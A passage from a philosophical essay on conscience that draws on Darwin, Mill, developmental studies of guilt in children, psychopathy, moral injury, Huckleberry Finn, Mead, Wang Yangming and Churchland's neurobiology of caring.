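Darwin's example is a migrating bird. In late autumn, swallows and house martins often migrate while they still have young in the nest. Darwin cites a naturalist who examined 36 nests at that season over two years and found dead young in twelve and abandoned eggs in another eight. Darwin suggests that while the mother is feeding her chicks, her maternal instinct is probably stronger than the urge to migrate. But the urge stays with her all day, and at a moment when the chicks are out of sight, she leaves. The urge stops when the journey ends. If she had a human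 mind, she could not help picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger in the north, and Darwin imagines the "agony of remorse" she would feel. He had no reason to think that real swallows feel it, because he doubted that any animal except humans can compare its past and future acts and approve or disapprove of them.

Darwin says people cannot avoid this kind of reflection. The nurse was afraid of her senior colleague for a minute or two. A year later she knows she was afraid but can hardly recall what was so frightening. She has never stopped caring about her patients or about what other nurses would think of her. Whenever she remembers that shift, she compares a faint impression of fear with concerns she still feels, and she is dissatisfied, as Darwin thinks any animal is when something thwarts a lasting instinct. She then resolves to act differently. In Darwin's words, "conscience looks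 backwards, and serves as a guide for the future".

Darwin's account already contains most of the network model. The nurse needs memory to recall the shift, reflection to make the comparison, some knowledge of what her group approves of, and the ability to plan. Darwin adds that people can learn from earlier remorse. Someone who still feels the temptation may resist it because she has learnt that the temptation will seem weak afterwards and that she will suffer for having given in. This suggests that backward-looking and forward-looking conscience share their parts, because a person uses what she felt about one act to predict how she will feel about the next.

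The contrast between brief desires and lasting instincts is less secure. Darwin says a man will feel no keen regret if the desire he acted on still seems as strong when he recalls it. Yet an alcoholic who has broken a promise to his children may feel terrible remorse while he still craves a drink. Darwin also admits in a note that hatred may last longer than any other feeling. By his reasoning, a man who had spared an enemy would reproach himself for it, and Darwin accepts that early humans probably felt such remorse.

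Some of Darwin's critics said that a thwarted instinct might explain slight regret but not "soul-shaking" remorse. He replied that remorse is just very strong repentance, as rage is very strong anger. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person can be bitterly disappointed, say at missing her last chance to see a dying friend, without accusing herself of anything. To explain the accusation, Darwin has to rely on what people learn early in life about praise and blame. The group's standards then explain more of remorse than his story about the swallow suggests.

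One of his own examples supports this. A magistrate in Western Australia reported that an Aboriginal man on his farm, whose wife had died of disease, believed he owed it to her to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with life in prison if he did. The man stayed for some months, grew very thin, could not rest or eat, and said his wife's spirit was haunting him. He then disappeared for more than a year and came back in excellent health. His other wife said he had killed a woman. The story is second-hand and comes from a colonial official, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, a mistaken conscience can cause as much suffering as a sound one.

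Butler would have objected that a feeling does not gain authority by lasting a long time. Darwin hardly tries to answer this. He says that the word "ought" seems merely to express awareness of a rule of conduct, wherever the rule came from, and that people even say a pointer dog ought to point. He can explain why the nurse feels she must speak, but he cannot show whether she is right to feel it.

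### Mill's mass of feeling

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), also put feeling at the centre of conscience. He argued that people obey a moral standard, even when nobody will reward or punish them, because breaching a duty causes them pain. In people with a good moral education, this feeling can make a serious breach seem impossible. Mill called it the "essence of Conscience". The Stanford Encyclopedia cites him for the view that conscience causes such feelings, but his words are closer to Fuss's view.

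Mill thought that in practice the feeling is never simple, because other feelings become attached to it through sympathy, love, fear, religion, memories of childhood and the wish for other people's respect. Together they form a "mass of feeling" that a person has to break through to do wrong and will probably meet again afterwards as remorse. Mill thought this complexity made moral obligation seem mysterious. He had some personal experience of it. O'Shea notes in *Godless Conscience* that Mill heard his conscience in his father's voice.

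If the nurse accepted this theory, she might decide that only a feeling in her own mind was holding her back, and try to get rid of it. Mill raised this objection himself. He replied that people who believe duty comes from God or from the nature of things also easily silence their consciences, and that the strength of their feeling is what restrains them too. This may well be true of what motivates people, but O'Shea points out that Mill does not seem to be explaining why anyone should obey her conscience, which is what the objector wants to know.

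Mill was more worried that thinking could destroy the feeling. He believed that moral feelings are acquired, and that a society can train people to feel guilty about almost anything, however absurd or harmful. But he thought wholly artificial feelings give way to the "dissolving force of analysis" when people become better educated and examine them. Someone who realized she felt bound to promote the general happiness only because her teachers had trained her to might stop feeling bound.

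Mill answered that this feeling has a natural basis in people's desire to be in unity with others. Anyone who lives among equals has to consider their interests, and as she cooperates with them she comes to treat their good as partly her own. When she examines this feeling, she finds she would not want to be without it. Darwin thought Mill should have gone further. He found it hard to deny that social feelings are innate in animals, and saw no reason why they should not be innate in people too. He predicted that later readers would see Mill's neglect of inheritance as a serious blemish.

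Mill's answer protects a general concern for other people better than it protects any particular rule, which may be an advantage. If the nurse who learned never to question her seniors examined her guilt about questioning them, she might find that it came only from the habits of one ward, and still be concerned for the patient. But McLeod's wife has already examined her guilt about dinner and still feels it. Analysis apparently works more slowly than Mill feared, and it may change a person's beliefs long before it changes her feelings.

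### Guilt and rule-keeping in young children

Darwin and Mill both assumed that people who feel worse about doing wrong will do less of it. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has tested this with young children. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) summarises three studies of about 100 families each. The studies followed children from infancy or toddlerhood, and two of them continued to early school age.

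To study guilt, the researchers made children believe they had broken something precious. An experimenter the child knew handed over an object, explained that it was special to her, and got the child to promise to be careful. She had rigged it to fall apart. When it did, she expressed mild regret, waited 60 seconds, asked what had happened, and left the room for half a minute. She came back with an identical object, as if she had mended the first, and reassured the child. Observers used video to score signs such as whether the child looked away, squirmed, confessed or apologised. Children who scored high on one sign tended to score high on the others, so the researchers combined them into a single measure of guilt.

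They tested whether children kept rules when left alone. Some had to stay away from very attractive toys their mother had forbidden, some had to keep tidying up, and some played a game for prizes they could win only by cheating.

*Guilt in young children* (2002) reports on 106 children who took the broken-object test at 22, 33 and 45 months. Those who showed more guilt were less likely to break rules at 56 months. Children who were generally more fearful also showed more guilt, and this guilt seemed to partly explain why they kept the rules. Children whose mothers relied more on asserting their power showed less guilt, contrary to what Freud would have predicted. Kochanska and Aksan suggest that such discipline makes children resentful, so that they blame the parent instead of themselves.

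Guilt and rule-keeping were related but distinct. In Kochanska and Aksan's analysis, two moderately correlated factors fitted the scores better than a single one. This fits the network model, in which separate parts work together, although the two factors explained less than half of the variation in any one measure. Children also roughly kept their rank in the group from one test to the next, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 would mean that the ranking never changed.

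Self-control can apparently make up for a lack of guilt. Kochanska, Barry and colleagues (2009), in *Guilt and Effortful Control*, followed two groups of 57 and 99 children and asked adults to rate their later behaviour. Among children who were not very prone to guilt, those with better self-control became less disruptive. Among highly guilt-prone children, self-control made no difference. The researchers suggest that memories of past wrongdoing make guilt-prone children uneasy enough to stop automatically, so they need less deliberate restraint. This resembles Darwin's account, but it is the researchers' interpretation of their results, and they did not measure the children's memories.

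A good relationship with a parent seems to help in a similar way. In *Developmental trajectory from early responses to transgressions to future antisocial behavior*, Kim, Kochanska and colleagues studied 102 families and another 186 low-income mothers and toddlers. Children who showed little discomfort after a mishap later behaved worse only if their relationship with the parent was insecure or unresponsive. These results complicate the network model's claim that damage to each part impairs conscience in its own way. A child may lack guilt and still behave well because she has good self-control or wants to cooperate with a parent she trusts, so researchers who looked only at her behaviour could miss the missing guilt.

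It is also unclear whether the toddlers felt guilt. Kochanska and Aksan found that young children show a blend of unpleasant emotions after a mishap, and they think it premature to separate guilt from shame at that age. Kim and colleagues avoid both words and call the feeling "tense discomfort". Vaish calls the evidence from such mishaps suggestive but inconclusive. A two-year-old might squirm because an adult looks upset, or because a fun toy is broken.

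*The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior* (Malti and Krettenauer, 2013) combined 42 studies in which 8,009 people aged 4 to 20 said what emotions somebody would have after a good or bad act. Those who expected moral emotions, such as guilt after doing wrong, behaved somewhat better. The effect was *d* = 0.39 for antisocial behaviour and 0.26 for helpful behaviour, both well short of what psychologists call large. Feeling seems to be one of many things that contribute to good conduct.

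### Psychopathy

Darwin described a man with no sympathy, whose bad desires are strong both when he acts on them and when he recalls them. Only fear of punishment and calculations about his own interests restrain him. Mill likewise thought that only outside rewards and punishments can make people without moral feelings act morally. Psychologists now use the term "psychopathy" for a personality that combines callousness and a lack of remorse with persistent antisocial behaviour.

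According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, psychopaths often have normal moral beliefs but do not feel remorse when they act against them. Some writers therefore say that psychopaths lack a conscience. In the network model, psychopaths would be the clearest case of people missing one part of the network.

Psychopaths' lack of guilt is partly a matter of definition, because Robert Hare's checklist, the standard instrument for diagnosing psychopathy in prisoners, includes lack of remorse among its items. The evidence is mixed on whether their moral knowledge is intact. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They judged both to be wrong even if an authority allowed them, possibly because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues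 removed that incentive by telling prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified the moral wrongs.

Many psychopaths can probably tell which acts other people consider wrong. It is much less certain that they accept those standards themselves, as conscience requires. A prisoner could sort the acts correctly without accepting the standards, much as a visitor might learn the table manners of a foreign country.

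Behaving badly does not necessarily mean lacking guilt. *Childhood Disorder* cites a study in which 39% of children diagnosed with conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, both marked by persistent misbehaviour, had clear deficits in guilt, compared with 5% of children without a diagnosis. The difference is large, but most of the diagnosed children did not have such deficits.

### Moral injury

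Other people go on suffering for years over something they did, saw or failed to prevent. The American psychiatrist Jonathan Shay noticed that Vietnam veterans usually recovered from horror, fear and grief unless somebody had also violated "what's right". *Defining Moral Injury* (Smith, 2026) traces how this observation grew into the concept of moral injury, which still has no agreed definition. Shay defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. The psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues included the lasting effects of committing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate one's deeply held moral beliefs. The nurse could suffer moral injury in Litz's sense, because she failed to prevent the overdose. Shay's definition would apply only if she had been betrayed, which is not in itself a matter of conscience.

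Researchers also disagree about whether to treat moral injury as an illness. The American Psychiatric Association now lists "moral problems", including moral injury, among the issues that are not diagnoses but may affect a patient's condition. Some researchers have proposed a "moral injury disorder" for severe cases that do not resolve. David Smith thinks the word "disorder" may make the problem sound too medical, and he regards distress at a violation of conscience as a normal reaction to injustice. The anthropologist Tine Molendijk has warned that people with political aims are using the concept so broadly that it means very little.

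If the distress is a normal reaction, conscience is excessive only when a person suffers more than her fault warrants, or long after suffering can do any good. David Smith gives the example of a soldier who sees a comrade desecrate enemy bodies and feels intense guilt and shame. The act was wrong, but the soldier who saw it may not be to blame. Smith recommends going through what such a person knew, intended and could have done, to help him separate the wrong act from his own responsibility for it. The nurse might find this only partly comforting, because although she did not calculate the dose, she saw the error.

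He also wants to define moral injury by universal standards of justice instead of each person's own beliefs. A counsellor may need such a standard to tell a person that his guilt is mistaken. But this definition would leave out anyone whose own standards are wrong. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt painful guilt about helping Jim even though he had done nothing to deserve it.

Guilt normally prompts people to make amends, so it may last longest when they can't, as when a soldier owes an apology to someone who has died. Chaplains and some therapists therefore use confession, penance or communal rituals, which give people something to do about an act they can't repair.

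### The pleasures of a good conscience

Malti and Krettenauer observe that research on moral emotions has focused on negative ones, although people also expect to feel proud after a good deed. Philosophers have given more attention to pleasant feelings. Rousseau promised that those who follow conscience will find joy in its approval. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation, Kant allowed that pleasure from doing one's duty can motivate a person to do it again.

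Darwin doubted that people need the prospect of pleasure or the fear of later dissatisfaction to make them act. A man who runs into a fire to save a stranger has no time to feel pleasure or to consider how dissatisfied he would be if he stayed outside. Satisfaction comes later, if at all. It is also a poor guide to whether a person has acted well, since a nurse taught never to question her seniors could stay silent when she should have spoken up and still go home content.

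Martin Luther accused the Catholic Church of terrorising people's consciences to keep control of them. He taught that a Christian can have a joyful conscience without taking any pride in herself, because God will forgive her sins. Even someone who has done wrong can feel this joy. If the nurse speaks up today and her colleague corrects the dose, she may be relieved and even a little proud, but she still kept quiet last year. To feel at peace about that, she would need forgiveness, perhaps from the patient she failed.

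## Culture and the group: where the standards of conscience come from

A nurse who has learned never to question her seniors can stay silent when she should speak up and still go home content, because she judges herself by the standards of her ward. In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, by contrast, Huckleberry Finn feels so guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery that he wishes he were dead, though almost every reader admires him for it.

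Huck, who is thirteen or fourteen, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. When Jim thinks they are close to a free state, he talks excitedly about freedom, and Huck realises what he has been helping him to do. Huck tells himself that he didn't take Jim from Miss Watson, but he knows he could have paddled ashore and told somebody. Jim then says he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or have the children stolen if their owner won't sell. Huck is shocked, because the owner has never done him any harm. He resolves to report Jim and at once feels "light as a feather". As he paddles off, Jim calls him the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white.

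### Sympathy and bad morality

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's lie to protect Jim as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. He uses "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, as distinct from judgements about what one ought to do. He points out that Huck has reasons only for turning Jim in. When Jim thanks him, Huck feels sick, but he doesn't weigh the claims of friendship or doubt that one person can own another. He regards his lie as weakness.

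Huck decides that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he stops trying to do right and resolves to do whatever is "handiest". Bennett thinks this is a mistake even for someone as kind as Huck, because people's sympathies fail them when they are angry or depressed, and principles can still guide them then. Huck didn't see that he could have kept principles but changed their content, by checking them against what he felt when he saw where they led. Bennett's example is Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Owen's poem about a man choking in a gas attack ends by calling it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting.

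People do not always act on their sympathies. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, praised his officers for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". He suffered from stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind. Bennett concludes that Himmler had ordinary sympathies and overrode them on principle. The evidence for this is thin, since Himmler had good reason to present himself as a man suffering for his duty. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who taught that the saved will rejoice when they see the damned in torment, seems to have had no such conflict.

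Bennett does not think sympathy should always prevail. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still hand the child over. But he offers no rule for deciding when sympathy should prevail, and it is hard to see how he could. A person cannot coherently call the moral principles she now holds bad, just as she cannot coherently say that she believes a particular claim and that it is false. She can only suspect that some of her principles are mistaken, without knowing which, and check all of them against her sympathies.

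### Was Huck's sympathy part of his conscience?

Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart and a deformed conscience". Bennett agrees with him that Huck's conscience was on the side of slavery. One reply is that Huck's sympathy was part of his conscience too. On this view, an old part of his conscience conflicts with a new part that he is acquiring by living with Jim, and he mistakes the new part for a temptation.

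The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds a related view, which Clarke (2020) explains in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*. Arpaly thinks Huck has seen so much evidence that Jim is a person like himself that he has come to perceive him as one, though he has never put this into words. If so, Huck acts for a good moral reason without knowing it. In *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, Taylor (2012) rejects the claim that Huck deserves no praise because he doesn't believe he ought to help Jim.

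The reply is attractive, but it makes it hard to say which feelings belong to conscience. If conscience judges by standards a person accepts, Huck's sympathy doesn't qualify on its own, because he accepts no standard by which helping a runaway is right. If a feeling can belong to conscience even when the person regards it as a temptation, it is unclear why the nurse's fear of her colleague doesn't belong to hers. One could answer that sympathy, unlike fear of a colleague, responds to what matters morally, but then we would have to know what is right before we could tell what belongs to a person's conscience. The network model requires only the weaker claim that people judge their acts partly by feeling, and that Huck's sympathy conflicted with the rules he had learned.

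Clarke's own objection comes from the end of the novel, which philosophers tend to ignore. Jim is locked in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Instead they drag out the rescue for three weeks to make it resemble an adventure story. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats, spiders and snakes. Huck shows no concern about any of this. Even on the raft, he had felt sorry for the man who owned Jim's children but not for the children.

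Clarke concludes that Huck's society had shaped his sympathies as well as his principles, so his sympathies could not reliably correct his principles. He cites the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argue that prejudice similarly distorts ordinary empathy. A novel is not evidence about how sympathy works, and Bennett could reply that Huck's sympathy did save Jim once. Still, a person who relies on sympathy to correct her upbringing has to account for how that upbringing affects whom she sympathises with.

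### Custom, parents and the baseball team

If both Huck's rules and some of his feelings came from rural Missouri, a group's standards must somehow be able to become a person's own. In his *Essays*, Montaigne attributes this to habit. He tells of a countrywoman who carried a calf in her arms every day and could still carry it when it had grown into an ox. Custom, he says, gains its authority gently and unnoticed, and its tyranny shows only later. He applies this to morality too, writing that the laws of conscience "are born of custom", although people say they come from nature.

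The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Thomas Hobbes with Montaigne as a sceptic about conscience. But whereas Montaigne thinks people of conscience follow the crowd without noticing, Hobbes complains in *Leviathan* (1651) that they cling to their own ideas. He says that "conscience" first meant knowledge that two people shared, and that people later gave this respected name to their own new opinions, however absurd, because they were so in love with them. Hobbes wanted citizens to treat the law as their public conscience, so he saw the problem as a lack of shared standards.

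Neither of them explains why breaking a custom should hurt, but Freud tried to. In his account, a small child depends on its parents' love and so gives in to their authority. It then takes that authority into its own mind as the superego, which watches and threatens the child as the parents once did. The child also has to give up attacking the parents who frustrate it, and the superego turns this unused aggression on the child as guilt. Freud allowed that a child with gentle parents might therefore still develop a harsh conscience. He added that children model the superego on their parents' superegos more than on their parents' behaviour, which would help explain how old standards survive for generations after people stop giving reasons for them.

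Freud's account fits guilt that seems out of proportion to the offence, but it makes conscience depend heavily on one or two people. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead described how a child takes in the standards of a whole group. He never wrote a book on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, his most famous work was compiled after his death from students' notes and unpublished manuscripts.

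In *Mind Self and Society*, Mead (1934) contrasts play with games. A child at play pretends to be a parent one minute and a teacher the next, and nothing connects the two roles. When she plays baseball, she can't field the ball properly unless she knows what everyone else on the team is about to do. She has to hold all their attitudes in mind, organised by the aim of the game, and control her own actions accordingly. Mead calls this organised set of attitudes the "generalized other". People form one for every group they belong to, including the whole community.

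Mead uses property as an example. A dog will fight for a bone without taking the other dog's point of view. A man who says "this is mine" expects everyone, himself included, to treat other people's belongings as he wants them to treat his. Mead thinks a person's moral principles are attitudes like this, which everyone in the community acknowledges. Huck had learned this attitude toward the ownership of slaves, so he could feel on Miss Watson's behalf the wrong he thought he was doing her.

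Mead's generalised other resembles Smith's impartial spectator, but it starts with the group's opinions, whereas Smith's spectator is supposed to be free of bias. Unlike Freud, Mead treats the self as mainly a matter of thought. In *Mind Self and Society*, he says that self-criticism "is essentially social criticism". Mead's account is better at explaining how the nurse knows what her ward would think of her than why she feels sick about it, so Mead and Freud may each have described a different part of what happens.

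### Is there an innate core?

Rousseau saw conscience as an innate principle that education can free from society's prejudices. He wanted young people to learn to examine the norms they inherit and replace them if necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his claim that reason often deceives people but "conscience never deceives us", and that conscience is to the soul what instinct is to the body.

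The Chinese philosopher and official Wang Yangming (1472–1529) had come to a similar view from within Confucianism. His central idea was *liangzhi*, usually translated as "innate knowing" or "pure knowing". The term comes from Mencius, who used it in the fourth century BCE for what people know without thinking, such as a small child's love for its parents. Mencius also observed that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not because they hoped for a reward.

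Wang thought that everybody has this knowledge in full and that selfish desires hide it, as clouds hide the sun. He said that even a robber knows he shouldn't rob, and will blush if someone calls him a robber. Moral effort therefore means removing selfish desires and acting on what one already knows. Wang denied that anyone can truly know what is right without doing it. A person who claims to know how to treat her parents but treats them badly doesn't yet really know. He wrote that if he examined a statement in his own mind and found it wrong, he would not dare to accept it as right, even if it came from Confucius.

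An innate core would easily explain how a person can reject what her group has taught her. Rousseau and Wang could both say that Huck's sickness at the thought of betraying Jim was his real conscience. His guilt is harder for them to explain. Wang can't blame selfish desire, because Huck feels guilty for someone else's sake and would have gained only relief by turning Jim in. Rousseau can blame "prejudices of our upbringing", but he gives Huck no way to tell a prejudice from an innate principle, because Huck absorbed the prejudice so early that it feels just as natural.

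The evidence from babies for an innate core of conscience is weaker than it once seemed. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. Most later reached for a character that had helped it up rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2024, a joint replication by dozens of laboratories found that infants chose the helper about half the time, as they would by chance. People may still be born with a readiness to care about others, as Darwin believed, but that is much less than a principle of justice, and it doesn't settle whom one should care about.

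### A conscience that answers to others

Many writers today avoid the dispute over where the standards come from by saying that a conscience can have any content. In *Modern Moral Conscience*, O'Shea objects to this neutrality and to the individualism that usually goes with it, the view that each person is the final authority on what her conscience requires.

He argues that both ideas are fairly recent. In Robert Bolt's play *A Man for All Seasons*, Thomas More, whom Henry VIII executed, says he cares less whether a belief is true than that *he* believes it. The real More thought that a person's conscience had to conform to the lawful decisions of a general council of the Church, and he warned against men who frame a conscience for themselves "with a glose of [their] own making".

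In his main argument, about why conscience is valuable, O'Shea questions the usual answer today, that it protects a person's integrity. If integrity means only that someone's beliefs and actions fit together, or that he is wholehearted about them, O'Shea doesn't see what is so good about it. He imagines a man who feels uneasy when his friends shout at women in the street but joins in to be accepted. The man behaves badly, but he would be worse if he felt no unease. If integrity means living by one's moral convictions, a self-righteous misogynist can have plenty of it. And if it means living by *sound* moral convictions, the soundness explains the value, and integrity adds little.

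O'Shea follows Brownlee in reserving the word "conscience" for people who are broadly aware of the moral quality of what they do. He compares this awareness to what a patient needs in order to consent to surgery. She must understand roughly what the operation involves, but she doesn't need her surgeon's expertise. Likewise, a person can be wrong about particular cases and still have a conscience, though not if she is blind to most of what matters. Critics might object that a society has to be neutral about what counts as conscience, because freedom of conscience would be worthless if it protected only correct beliefs. O'Shea replies that the law can protect sincere convictions whether or not they come from conscience.

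His argument about value is persuasive, but it doesn't force anyone to change the definition, because one can equally say that Himmler had a conscience and that it was worth nothing. Another problem with the narrower definition is that, if Huck is blind to the wrong of slavery, the guilt that torments him may not come from conscience, although it has every other mark of it.

O'Shea thinks that people become morally aware largely with the help of others, who give them a moral vocabulary, tell them stories about crises of conscience, and correct them. He insists that this does not make conscience a mere channel for social pressure, because each person still has to examine herself. But communities can be corrupt, so he needs a way to judge which ones should shape a conscience. He borrows one from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who judges a tradition by how well it copes when its own methods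 stop working. For example, a hospital ward that claims to put patients first but forbids junior nurses to speak up has failed by its own standards if a patient dies of an overdose that a junior nurse had noticed. If the ward can explain why it failed and change the rule, it has a better claim to its nurses' trust. The test is less useful for judging a cruel community that consistently follows its own standards.

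### Tradition and conscience among Chinese adolescents

Most philosophers who describe conscience as an individual's private authority are from Western countries, so it is useful to know how people elsewhere rank it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *A study on the moral autonomy of adolescents*, analysed 8,488 responses to a national survey of people aged 12 to 20 in mainland China. One question asked respondents to rank the grounds on which they judge whether behaviour is ethical. Overall, "traditional moral concepts" ranked first and "one's own conscience" second, with little difference among the remaining options.

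This ranking may not mean that these adolescents trust tradition more than their own conscience. Chen and Wang do not give percentages for it in their text, so it is hard to tell how large the gap was. Interviewers asked the questions face to face, and the publicity department of a provincial Communist Party committee helped to collect the data, which may have encouraged respectable answers. The question was also about judging behaviour in general, whereas conscience concerns one's own. It presented tradition and conscience as rivals, but someone who learned her standards from tradition and now applies them to herself could reasonably pick either.

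The word for conscience may matter too. The ordinary Chinese term, *liangxin*, literally means "good heart" and also goes back to Mencius, so it suggests something with moral content of its own more than something empty. The respondents respected tradition, but about 29% said they were dissatisfied with the moral state of their society, and the problem they chose most often was corruption.

### How can conscience criticise the group?

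People have found fault with their own groups, as when they rejected slavery or when wards changed their rules. This can seem impossible if people learn to judge from their group and even their sympathies are shaped by it. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who also traces the standards of conscience largely to the group, faces this problem as much as Montaigne and Mead do.

Part of the explanation is that no group teaches only one thing. Clarke notes that white Missourians disagreed about whether it was acceptable to split up families when selling slaves, or to sell a slave "down the river" to the harsher plantations of the South. Huck strongly disapproves of separating families. When Jim first tells him he ran away because Miss Watson planned to sell him to New Orleans, Huck promises to keep the secret and feels no guilt about it for several chapters. Clarke suggests that one inherited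 norm was silencing another. The nurse whose ward taught her never to question seniors also learned there that patients come first, and with today's chart she can't follow both rules. She can see from the conflict that one of them must yield, but not which one. A Missourian could have resolved his own conflict by keeping slaves and never separating them from their children.

New experience can help to decide the matter. One night, Huck hears Jim grieving for his wife and children, and concludes that Jim cares about his family as much as white people do about theirs. "It don't seem natural, but I reckon it's so," he says, because everyone had taught him otherwise. But people can also protect a belief by treating each awkward fact as an exception. When Jim later gives up his chance of escape to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside", which lets him admire Jim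 and go on believing in slavery. Clarke blames Huck's earlier decision not to bother about right and wrong. If Huck had kept thinking, he might have asked whether other black people were also unlike what he had been taught.

A person can also appeal to people outside the group. Mead says in *Mind Self and Society* that someone can oppose everybody around her only by "setting up a higher sort of community" in her mind, one that outvotes the actual one and includes the voices of the past and the future. She uses the same ability with which she learned the group's standards, but applies it to a larger group. Mead adds that she can answer her community back and may persuade it to change its mind. He calls the set of attitudes she has taken over from others the "me", and her response to them the "I".

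This explains more than conflicting norms or new experience do, because it shows how a person can use a capacity she learned from her group to judge that group. Its weakness is that she chooses whom to imagine. Himmler, too, looked beyond the people of his own time, and told his doctor that the soil had to be cleansed or it would never bear fruit. Imagining a larger community corrects a person's judgement only if she includes those her acts would harm, and a bad morality usually starts by excluding them.

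Reading can introduce someone to people she would not have thought to consider, and they may say things she could not have invented. Abolitionists crossed the Mississippi from Illinois to hand out pamphlets in Missouri, and Huck evidently knew what they wanted, so he could have found out why they wanted it. Owen wrote his poem for readers who had never seen a gas attack. Many literary scholars read the end of Twain's novel as an allegory aimed at white Americans of the 1880s, who condemned slavery but seldom questioned the new laws that kept black people unequal. But books do not always improve people. Tom Sawyer has read far more than Huck, and he gets his ideas for tormenting Jim from adventure novels.

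### Do moral intuitions respond to reasons?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In his best-known example, a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people still call this wrong after they run out of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Haidt's finding that conservatives and liberals rely on different emotions, such as disgust on one side and anger at unfairness on the other. It concludes that if conscience merely expresses such intuitions, discussion may do little to change it.

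The example is weaker than it looks. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants didn't believe the brother and sister would come to no harm, so they did have a reason for their judgement. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument for tolerating the couple's behaviour. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had to think for a while before answering.

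Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) divided 1,143 university students between classes on the ethics of eating meat and classes on charitable giving. Each student read an article and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus receipts showed that the share of larger food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a later study by the same researchers, the change in purchases disappeared within a few weeks.

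So some people's moral opinions do respond to reasons, though slowly. But the students discussed the article in groups, and some may have been responding to their classmates as much as to the argument. That would fit Haidt's view, since he has always allowed that people can change one another's intuitions by talking. A nurse who begins to doubt her ward's rule about seniors may likewise need to hear another nurse question it before she trusts her own doubt.

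## Three models of how the parts work together

Suppose the nurse now doubts the ward's rule about seniors after hearing a colleague question it. She has about a minute to turn that doubt, her memory of last year, her picture of what the drug could do and her dread of a scene into a single decision. Three modern models describe how people do this. Patricia Churchland starts from the attachments that mammals form, the philosopher Paul Thagard and his co-author Tracy Finn start from gut feelings, and the philosopher Jeffrey White starts from how far a person opens up to a situation.

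### Churchland: attachment, reward and habit

In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, Churchland (2015) explains why people care before she explains how they decide. She traces morality to four brain processes: caring, learning local practices, recognising what others feel and want, and solving social problems. She thinks other animals have all four to some degree.

Churchland's account of caring, in a speech published as *2016 AAAS Induction* (2020), begins with food. Warm-blooded animals could hunt at night, but gram for gram they had to eat ten times as much as cold-blooded ones. This made intelligence an advantage, so they evolved young with immature brains that could go on learning after birth. Such young die unless somebody looks after them. Churchland thinks evolution modified the circuits by which an animal looks after itself, so that a mother felt pain when her young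 were away and pleasure when they were close. In some species this care spread to mates, kin and friends. The introduction to her book *Conscience* (2019), printed as *Book Excerpt from Conscience*, simplifies this to "attachment begets caring, and caring begets morality".

Churchland became convinced that biology was relevant to morality by learning about voles. Prairie voles mate for life and the males guard the nest, while montane voles, which look much the same, part after mating. Prairie voles have far more receptors for the hormone oxytocin in one part of the brain's reward system, and Churchland told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2019 interview that bonding between mates depends critically on these receptors. That claim now looks too strong, because Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported in 2023 that prairie voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still bonded with their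 mates. Churchland had already warned that scientists know much less about oxytocin in humans. People may still need attachments to develop a conscience, but how the brain produces them is less clear than it seemed.

Besides caring about people, the nurse has to learn how to behave on a ward. She does this through the reward system, which links the basal ganglia, old structures deep in the brain, with the newer frontal cortex. Approval feels good and disapproval feels bad, so a child repeats what her family praises and stops doing what they disapprove of. She also copies them without noticing. Eventually much of this becomes habit, and she hardly considers some options. According to Churchland, "something like a conscience" emerges as the brain takes in the group's norms and solves social problems.

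Churchland regards norms as practical solutions, so she expects them to vary with circumstances. Her example is the nineteenth-century Inuit. When two men quarrelled over a woman, each had a day or so to compose a nasty song about the other. After they performed the songs in front of everybody, the quarrel had to stop, because a group on the edge of survival could not risk its hunters killing each other.

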